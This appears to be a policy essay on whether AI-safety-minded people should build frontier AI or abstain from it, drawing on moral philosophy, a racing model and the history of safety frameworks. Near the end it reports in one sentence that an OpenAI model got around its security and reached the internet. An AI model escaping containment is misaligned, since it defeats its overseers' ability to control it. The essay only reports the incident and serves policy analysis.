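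It is unclear how much difference the speech made. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that week's General Assembly, so many of the Council's members were already worried. The United States was not persuaded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that concerns about control were no reason to pause development or create new global bodies. The United States and China did pursue a notification mechanism for AI incidents, but Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the American treasury secretary had mentioned talks about one before the Council met.

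Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, responded most directly to the speakers. He said that the technology's own leaders were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", and that they were right. A plea for regulation is striking when it comes from people who would have to obey it, and Bengio cannot make that kind of plea. But he is freer to say that the companies could slow down now if they chose to, and he did say so.

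Bengio is also unusual among people who refuse to build frontier AI. His standing comes largely from decades of research that helped make frontier AI possible, and he had it before he turned against the race. A young researcher who took his advice and turned down a first job at Anthropic would not have a Turing Award to rely on. His example shows that someone with an established reputation can stay out of the companies without losing access to governments, but it offers much less evidence about how to build that reputation from outside them.

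Bengio's letter warns about races with an example from 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control and the plan failed because neither side would leave the race first. The example supports his case less than he suggests, because the United States was the only country that had the bomb, and its offer would have meant little if it hadn't.

### Believing oneself the most careful

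In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that an AI developer's sincere concern for safety can make it less willing to give up its lead for safety's sake. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team there before leaving in late summer 2026.

Zarkesh starts from the belief that the world is better off if the people developing the most powerful AI understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. He once shared this belief and still regards it as sincere. Anyone who thinks Anthropic fits this description better than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, since its falling behind would seem to harm the world as well as the company. A safety measure that might make Anthropic lose its lead therefore has to promise an enormous benefit, and Zarkesh writes that he was gradually disturbed by how high this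 bar seemed to be.

He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether to do research on capabilities. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He says competition also led Anthropic to drop safety policies, such as its commitment to pause and its decision to stop offering businesses "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company doesn't keep their data.

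If Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead, every reason to think better of a rival weakens that justification. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors, above all Altman and OpenAI. Employees have a similar incentive, because many of them built their identities around doing good and find it painful to consider that their work may have done harm. As Anthropic's competitors came to share more of its concerns, Zarkesh found that possibility harder to dismiss.

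Trust matters for safety norms because companies can't agree to slow down without some of it. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among laboratories' most closely guarded figures. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He admits that the figures only roughly indicate how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may favor a way of pacing development that suits its own position. But any scheme will face reasonable objections, so a company that distrusts its rivals and wants to stay ahead can always find a respectable reason to reject the next proposal.

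Zarkesh praises Anthropic for its precedents on safety and transparency, its alignment research, its work with politicians and its efforts to warn the public. He also lists its recent sacrifices: bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But he finds the company's overall effect on the world hard to justify, partly because he believes it has sped up the AI race. He doesn't ask it to close, because he thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to improve the course of AI, provided it questions some of the beliefs that got it there.

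The letter is therefore weaker support for refusing to build than Bengio's appeal, but it exposes a gap in the case for staying. A company may be able to keep its lead only by giving up any safety measure that threatens it, and in that case the lead gives it little power to set an example of restraint. The problem gets worse if several companies each believe they are the most careful, as Bengio says the American ones do. Each will then treat staying ahead as a duty, even though at most one of them can be right.

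Anthropic's defenders can reply that an incentive to distrust rivals doesn't make the distrust mistaken. OpenAI might be as careless as a worried competitor imagines. The six-week training delay also shows that a company can accept a setback, although a short delay is easier to accept than permanently losing the lead. Leaving creates biases too. Zarkesh writes that he didn't realize how much his reasoning was motivated until he had left, which is believable, but someone who has just given up a job at Anthropic also has a reason to conclude that leaving was right.

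### George the chemist

The moral argument for refusing is older than frontier AI. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has a young family and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he turns the job down, it will go to someone without his scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously. Taking the job would bring in money his family needs and could slow the research.

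The colleague is making the case for staying at the frontier. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, would say George should clearly accept the job. Utilitarianism holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams called negative responsibility. On this view, George is answerable for the zealous chemist's extra progress if he refuses, and his own opposition to the weapons is just one more feeling to weigh.

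Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong in George's case, but his deeper complaint was that utilitarians find it obvious. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make his life his own. If he must abandon it whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation, he becomes a channel for their projects and loses his integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between people's actions and their deepest convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* presents much of his work as a search for an ethics that doesn't alienate people in this way. *Preliminary objection to Williams* reads him as attacking the utilitarian's detached viewpoint more than negative responsibility itself. George may sincerely find that he cannot take part, and the utilitarian calculation cannot take that into account.

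An AI researcher in George's position, certain that a more reckless person would take the job, may therefore still refuse it. But Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon a captain about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim kills one, and Williams accepted that Jim should probably do it. Someone who thinks careful staff could prevent human extinction will say the researcher's choice resembles Jim's, because so many lives depend on it. But Jim knows that nineteen people will live, while the researcher is only guessing that working at the company will make any difference.

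### "Someone else will do it"

Two years later, Glover (1975) took on the excuse directly in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He observed that few people take it seriously in its worst uses, such as when a hired assassin says that the client would have found another gunman. But he also saw that the argument is very hard to answer for anyone who judges decisions entirely by their consequences. If the victim dies either way, it isn't obvious what the assassin's refusal would have achieved.

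Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, the whole village goes hungry, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who contributes a thousandth of a dangerous model can't treat that share as nothing.

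Kagan (2011) uses expected value to address similar cases, in which enough people doing something causes harm although no single act seems to matter. If a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales, each purchase has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so on average a customer is responsible for one chicken. A refusal to work on AI could have the same structure if a project was delayed only after losing, say, its 25th engineer.

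Neither answer helps someone whom an employer is certain to replace. A bandit who stays home saves no beans if another bandit takes his place, and a project that fills every vacancy never reaches its 25th loss. For such cases, Glover looked at the wider effects of a choice. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains his idea of a spiral, in which an act that appears to make no difference leads to effects that do. An engineer's refusal might make it easier for the next to refuse, while accepting might make the work seem normal. If the choice has no such effects, its consequences give the engineer no reason to refuse.

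The fact that someone else would take the job may not be a reason to accept it. Someone whose replacement would do the same work just as carefully has no influence over safety to lose. A researcher can't consistently excuse the danger by saying the system would be built anyway and also claim to be needed for the safety work, unless the replacement would be as good at building the system but worse at making it safe. This is possible, and George's colleague claims it, but a person who wants the job should be suspicious of such a convenient claim.

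Replacement is also certain less often than the phrase "someone else will do it" suggests. The person who fills a vacancy usually leaves another job, so some employer ends up short a researcher unless the opening draws a newcomer into the field. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies competing repeatedly for the same small group of people, with frequent departures interrupting projects that depend on trust and accumulated knowledge. Senior researchers are therefore probably harder to replace than junior ones, whether they build dangerous systems or work on making them safe.

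### Taking part

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask whether one person's participation makes a difference. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much they changed the result. His best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman's contribution mattered much. Kutz thought each airman was still accountable for taking part.

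On this view, an AI engineer who helps build a dangerous model is accountable for doing so even if the company could replace them within a day. A willing replacement changes who is complicit but doesn't make taking part any more innocent. This explains the intuition about the hired assassin better than Glover's search for side effects does, because we can condemn the assassin without first finding out whether another was available.

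The comparison with an assassin is unfair to a careful builder in one important way. An assassin intends the victim to die, while the builder hopes nobody will and joins to make the disaster less likely. But this defence works only if joining does make it less likely, which depends on how a careful company affects its rivals.

It is also hard to say where complicity ends. It might extend to safety researchers, to outside evaluators whose approval reassures customers, and to a nonprofit that accepts help from the company that supplies AI developers with chips. If all of them are equally complicit, the concept offers little guidance about which jobs to refuse. A more useful version would consider how close the work is to the harm, so that someone who designs a system's training would bear more responsibility than someone who tests it for dangerous behaviour.

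A consequentialist can reply more bluntly that the refuser's moral purity does nothing for the people at risk. Glover discussed a principle he took from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but must not come through me. He suspected that it could express a possessive attitude towards one's own virtue. Williams answered in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976) that a person who refuses need not be thinking about their virtue at all. George, for example, can turn the job down because of what the weapons do to people.

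That defends George's motives, but if the zealous chemist takes the job and the weapons arrive sooner, George's refusal has still made things worse for their victims, even if he was entitled to refuse. An AI researcher who expects a reckless replacement faces the same choice, and can't honestly justify refusing by claiming that it preserves influence.

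## How one actor's restraint affects its rivals

People who want careful developers to stay at the frontier expect that if one of them holds back, its rivals will carry on at the same speed or become more careless. People who favour refusing to build frontier AI expect the rivals to relax a little because they have one fewer competitor to beat. Both could happen at once, so the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

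### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure to hurry when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their precautions don't affect the outcome.

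Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities vary randomly between 0 and µ. When µ is small, the teams are so evenly matched that cutting corners can decide the race, but when µ is large, the more capable team usually wins.

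Suppose n teams compete and none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own. All choose the same safety level, s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the gain from winning is se. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or total safety if that exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

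If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones are more careful. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins. When it leads the runner-up by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to take so much risk that it would do no better than by letting the leader win.

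The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and so do extra teams in most conditions. Ignorance makes it safer, because a team that can't tell it is behind, or that a rival is close, has less reason to gamble. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams gamble in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

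### Who drops out matters

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but a team that withdraws also reduces the number of competitors. In a race where five hostile teams know each other's capabilities and µ is 1, removing one team lowers the average risk from 83 to 80 per cent.

The average combines very different effects for leaders and followers. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and an enmity of 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so its safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the runner-up withdraws, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 per cent. But if the leader withdraws, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and the risk rises to 90 per cent. In this model, a close second place is a bad position for a developer worried about safety, because its presence makes the leader hurry.

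Enmity also affects whether a team would want to withdraw. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model and gives each team's expected payoff as S/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)S/n, where S is the average safety of the race. A team that withdraws gives up the first term but benefits from a safer race among the others. With five teams, µ at 1 and an enmity of 0.4, leaving is slightly better for a team that doesn't yet know its rank, with an expected payoff of about 0.277 compared with 0.270 for staying. At an enmity of 1, leaving has an expected payoff of zero, because the team sees no value in a rival's success. Zarkesh's worry that Anthropic has an incentive to distrust OpenAI is partly that enmity will make restraint look pointless.

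The model leaves out the main argument for continuing to build frontier AI, which is that a more careful developer can teach its rivals better safety habits. All the teams in the model have the same values and would take the same risks in the same position, and none can change the others' habits.

There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and the momentum of the first round all affected how safely they played. If companies respond to falling behind as the title describes, a careful company that takes the lead could make its rivals less careful, which would work against the race to the top. But the races were short, the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and an unsafe choice endangered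 only the participant who made it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

### A worked example

A rough calculation can include the two things missing from the model, a developer that really is more careful and its influence on the others. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that whichever developer leads when AI becomes dangerous determines the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 0.20 if a rival leads and 0.10 if the careful developer does. If the careful developer builds, it has a 0.3 chance of leading, and its example lowers its rivals' risk by 0.02, to 0.18. But its presence also makes everyone hurry, which adds an amount a to the risk whoever leads. The total is then:

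0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.18 + a = 0.156 + a

If the developer stays out and says nothing, the risk is 0.20. Building therefore helps only if a is below 0.044.

Most of that 0.044 does not come from influence. The chance that the careful developer will lead in place of a riskier rival accounts for 0.030. Its example accounts for only 0.014, because the example matters only when a rival leads. Someone could therefore accept this case for building while doubting that the race to the top changes rivals' behavior much.

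If the developer could instead lower its rivals' risk by the same 0.02 from outside, through research, public argument or support for a law, staying out would leave a risk of 0.18. Building would then help only if a were below 0.024. The limit on a also depends on how careful the developer really is. If its own risk were 0.15 instead of 0.10, the limit would fall from 0.044 to 0.029 for a developer that would otherwise stay silent, and from 0.024 to 0.009 for one that could influence its rivals from outside.

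Nobody has measured any of these quantities. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so the risks of 0.20 and 0.10 can't be calculated from past cases. Epoch's index shows who leads now, which is a rough guide to who will lead when it matters most. Amodei's account of recruits and practice X suggests that a company's example has some effect, but gives no way to convert that effect into a probability. In 2019, *To regulate or not* explained that it relied on modelling because there was not yet enough data on the AI race. Researchers have since learned much more about the lags between companies, but they can't determine from those lags how much of the hurry any one company causes.

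Even a good estimate of how many months a developer speeds up its rivals would need to be converted into risk. Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose one extra year would halve the rivals' risk, from 0.20 to 0.10, with each month contributing equally. Each month lost would then add about 0.008. Building would stop being worthwhile if it brought dangerous AI forward by a little more than five months, or by just under three if the developer could have had the same influence from outside. The more valuable extra time is, the harder it is to justify a company that speeds up the whole field, so Amodei's argument for pacing the field also raises the standard Anthropic has to meet.

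### The Claude that stayed private

Anthropic's decision not to release its first chatbot is a well-known case of one AI company holding back while others went ahead. In *Core Views*, Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research. Singh writes in *Anthropic* that some of the company's roughly 50 staff worried that a release would push other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023.

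Amodei has given slightly different accounts of what the delay achieved. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that it lasted roughly six months and was partly meant to avoid starting a race. In an interview reported by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic lost its lead in consumer AI. A gain of a few months sounds about right. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, says ChatGPT was released about three months after Amodei's decision. After that, keeping Claude private could do little to slow anyone down, so the rest of the delay probably gained the world very little.

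Rivals may have felt competitive pressure even in the first three months. In 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders decided to launch ChatGPT quickly after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic's model helped start a race even though Anthropic kept it private to avoid one. To rivals, training a model without selling it shows less restraint than never training it, because the company could release it at any time.

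This supports part of the argument against pausing unilaterally, since a less patient company determined the release date and won most of the customers. But Anthropic didn't lose its influence. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible than other chief executives because he had held Claude back, and in July 2023 Amodei testified before the US Senate. The delay may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but by March 2024 it had released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Anthropic only delayed a product release and kept training models throughout, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that stopped training for years.

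Amodei said in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". His doubt is reasonable, because a few extra months in 2022 were less useful to safety research than a few months would be now. He thinks researchers could learn little about alignment from the models of that period.

Later delays show how rivals and investors respond when a much larger company holds back. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic. For half of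 that time, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use Mythos. The delay gave those partners time to prepare, but it apparently didn't persuade the Chinese developer to wait.

When Anthropic announced its training delay in November, OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems should become and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. The proposal was for the whole industry and did not commit OpenAI to a matching delay. OpenAI had already postponed training its most powerful models in September because one of them had got around its security and reached the internet, not because a rival had stopped.

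Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan. Shares can rise for many reasons, and six weeks is not long, but the reaction is some evidence that investors don't always penalise caution. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research to improve the next one. Rivals would lose little by ignoring this wait, so it is a better test of Anthropic's procedures than of anyone's willingness to follow.

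### When the United States gave up biological weapons

The United States is a clearer case of an actor that gave up something it could already build. It had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War when President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that it would renounce them, destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence. The decision was partly strategic. American officials thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

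Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons helped to produce a treaty, because a ban would have been much harder to negotiate while the United States was still making the weapons. Britain had already drafted a ban, and Nixon endorsed its principles in the same announcement. The Soviet Union at first insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, but it dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and nearly every country has since joined.

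The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s, a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat developed weapons alongside military laboratories, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, defected to the United States and later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better.

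American restraint therefore had a large effect on the norm that states adopted, but very little on whether the Soviet Union, its main rival, obeyed that norm. It probably didn't cause the Soviet programme to expand, since that programme was decades older than Nixon's decision and Soviet scientists had their own reasons for wanting to catch up in molecular biology. But Alibek's account shows that a country can make a real sacrifice and still fail to convince its rival. The United States closed its programme, and people whose job was to compete with it took the closure as evidence of deception.

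A frontier developer that stopped building would be in a weaker position than the United States was when it gave up biological weapons. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its diplomats didn't depend on the biological programme for their standing. Biological weapons also had no customers, whereas an AI company that stops gives up a product people want to buy, and its rivals can earn money by ignoring its example.

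### Has Anthropic made everyone hurry?

Perrigo reported in 2024 that some critics thought Anthropic's frontier models increased competitive pressure, however useful its safety research was. The evidence for this has since grown. Anthropic now often has the highest-scoring model, which gives OpenAI and Google a score to beat. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's investor prospectus to mean that its main business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has commitments for roughly $800 billion of computing power. Some of that money would have gone to other AI companies if Anthropic had not existed, but probably not all of it.

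The charge also covers what Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. Several of them helped discover scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and they led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. These were major contributions to the race, but they can't count against a decision to keep Anthropic running, because shutting it down wouldn't undo them.

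Anthropic defends itself partly by saying that it has tried not to speed up the field. In *Core Views*, it wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and that it began to release Claude only once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Not publishing prevents rivals from copying a method, but they can still hurry to match a product. The release policy would have helped more, since a model that trails the leaders gives them little reason to speed up. But by Claude 3, Anthropic was releasing models that led the field on some measures.

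Amodei replies that he uses "race to the top" to mean setting an example, not rushing to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing its influence against how much it speeds up AI development, but he believes its record supports the strategy. Its defenders can also point out that OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers were already competing hard, and that most of Anthropic's engineers would have worked for one of them if Anthropic had closed.

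That last argument is good but incomplete. Three close competitors can push each other harder than two, even if moving the same engineers to other companies leaves the total amount of work unchanged. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, the leader takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close. Racing can do harm beyond making AI arrive sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing diverts resources from safety research, makes rival states less likely to cooperate and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

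Anthropic has probably made the field move faster, especially since 2024, and Amodei has admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field." But no one knows whether the speed-up is a few weeks or more than a year. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this describes one company's progress, not its effect on rivals. The rivals' internal records would be better evidence, because they could show whether a company moved a release or cut short a safety test in response to Anthropic. In the worked example, a speed-up of less than five months would still favour building over silent abstention, while a year would clearly count against building.

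### What rivals can check

If developers could verify each other's restraint, a company could offer to slow down if the others did too, instead of having to choose between racing and stopping alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out slowing frontier development alone. Without verification, a company could make a conditional offer without intending to keep it, so rivals would find it hard to accept. A rival that agreed would risk keeping a promise that the other side was secretly breaking, as the United States did in the 1970s.

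The effect of verification depends on what information it reveals. In the racing model, teams that learn each other's capabilities often take more risks, because they discover how close the race is. OpenAI's publication of its perplexity losses, which Zarkesh welcomed as an olive branch, could have this effect if the companies remain hostile. The teams in the model have no way to make binding promises about their precautions. A safer inspection scheme would confirm that nobody was exceeding an agreed limit on training while revealing as little as possible about how good anyone's models were. Keeping everything secret isn't a solution either, because secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

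Frontier AI might be easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect. A weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, but training a frontier model takes enormous data centres that use a great deal of electricity. But finding a data centre is much easier than knowing what its chips are doing, and a developer could keep improving its methods during a pause without starting a large training run. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections, and the United States accepted a treaty without them partly because it thought the weapons had little military value.

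Verification makes the ability to build frontier AI more valuable, though it weakens the case for building it. In the worked example, if a is 0.044, building and silently staying out are equally risky, at 0.20. Suppose the developer then offers its rivals a joint slowdown that would cut the risk to 0.10. If they can't check that it is keeping its word, they might accept with probability 0.1, which would lower the expected risk to 0.19. If they can check, and the probability of acceptance rises to 0.5, the expected risk falls to 0.15. A company that has closed its laboratory for good has nothing to offer in such a deal. One that has stopped but could restart within a few months can still make the offer, and it may be more believable because it has already stopped.

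## How safety practices spread between AI companies

Rivals carried on when Anthropic held back Claude and later Mythos, but a company can also set an example that competitors can follow with little sacrifice. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. GovAI describes it as the first such framework from any AI company and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. If leading developers do set norms by example, the RSP is where we would most expect to see it.

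### An idea from outside the companies

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came largely from people who did not build frontier AI. By 2023, the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude to see whether they could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. METR developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, and together they pitched it to AI developers.

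The core of such a policy is an if-then commitment. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must have particular safeguards ready before going further. People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could agree on such a rule, because it required little until tests found a dangerous capability. METR also suggested that a developer might carry on without the safeguards if rivals were scaling up recklessly and every other remedy had failed, provided it told its staff, its board and governments.

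Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own explanation of the concept. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled its original hopes that the policy would make safeguards a requirement for launching its own models and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could manage alone, it hoped governments would see the danger and help.

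METR could not have run this experiment itself because it had no models to apply a policy to. But it needed only one willing developer, and Anthropic may not have been the only candidate.

### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk, and OpenAI said it would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged both, and the three are very similar, since they all tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

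It's unclear from the order of publication how much of this was copying, because METR's idea was available to everyone and the British government was asking for much the same thing. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and "responsible capability scaling" was first on its list of topics. OpenAI replied in October that it was already developing such a policy. OpenAI may have started after reading Anthropic's policy, but that had been published only five weeks earlier, and OpenAI could well have produced a framework by the following spring if Anthropic had never existed.

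Outside pressure was more visible in the next step. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a second summit opened in Seoul, where 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that February, which suggests that the deadline influenced them more than Anthropic's example did. The example still mattered indirectly, because governments could ask for something that companies had already shown they could write. Fifteen companies besides Anthropic signed in Seoul, so if GovAI's count of 11 is right, at least four of them still had no comparable framework in early 2026.

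The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. On paper, 16 companies had now adopted the most demanding part of the RSP, but each would choose its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them.

### What legislators took over

Under three sets of rules, frontier developers are now required or expected to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. The European Union's Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says companies' voluntary frameworks helped inform all three, and GovAI calls them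 a foundation for the rules.

This is probably the RSP's largest effect. A company that already publishes a framework would struggle to convince a legislature that publishing one is impossible. Legislators had more trouble enacting requirements that went beyond what companies were already doing. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar prohibition in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's transparency law.

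Non-builders did much of the work on SB 53 and the EU code. Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin works, co-sponsored SB 53, and Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that wrote the code. The code goes further than SB 53 in one respect. Its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, although they largely set the criteria themselves.

Under SB 53, California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. That should make existing promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a goal in the RSP does not have to become an obligation the state can enforce.

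### What Anthropic thought had failed

In a February 2026 assessment of its own policy that was unusually candid for a company, Anthropic counted its ASL-3 standard as a success. To meet the standard, it built classifiers that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It activated the safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. The classifiers are better evidence of leadership by example than the frameworks are, because Anthropic had to make them work on a commercial product. Anthropic also changed the standard in May 2025. According to its version history (Anthropic 2026), ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

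The thresholds did not produce the agreement Anthropic had hoped for. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company in this position can add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did, but it has little evidence to convince a sceptical rival or government.

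The threshold for AI research had the same problem. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had contained the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but a threshold that moves up as models approach it is a poor basis for agreement between companies.

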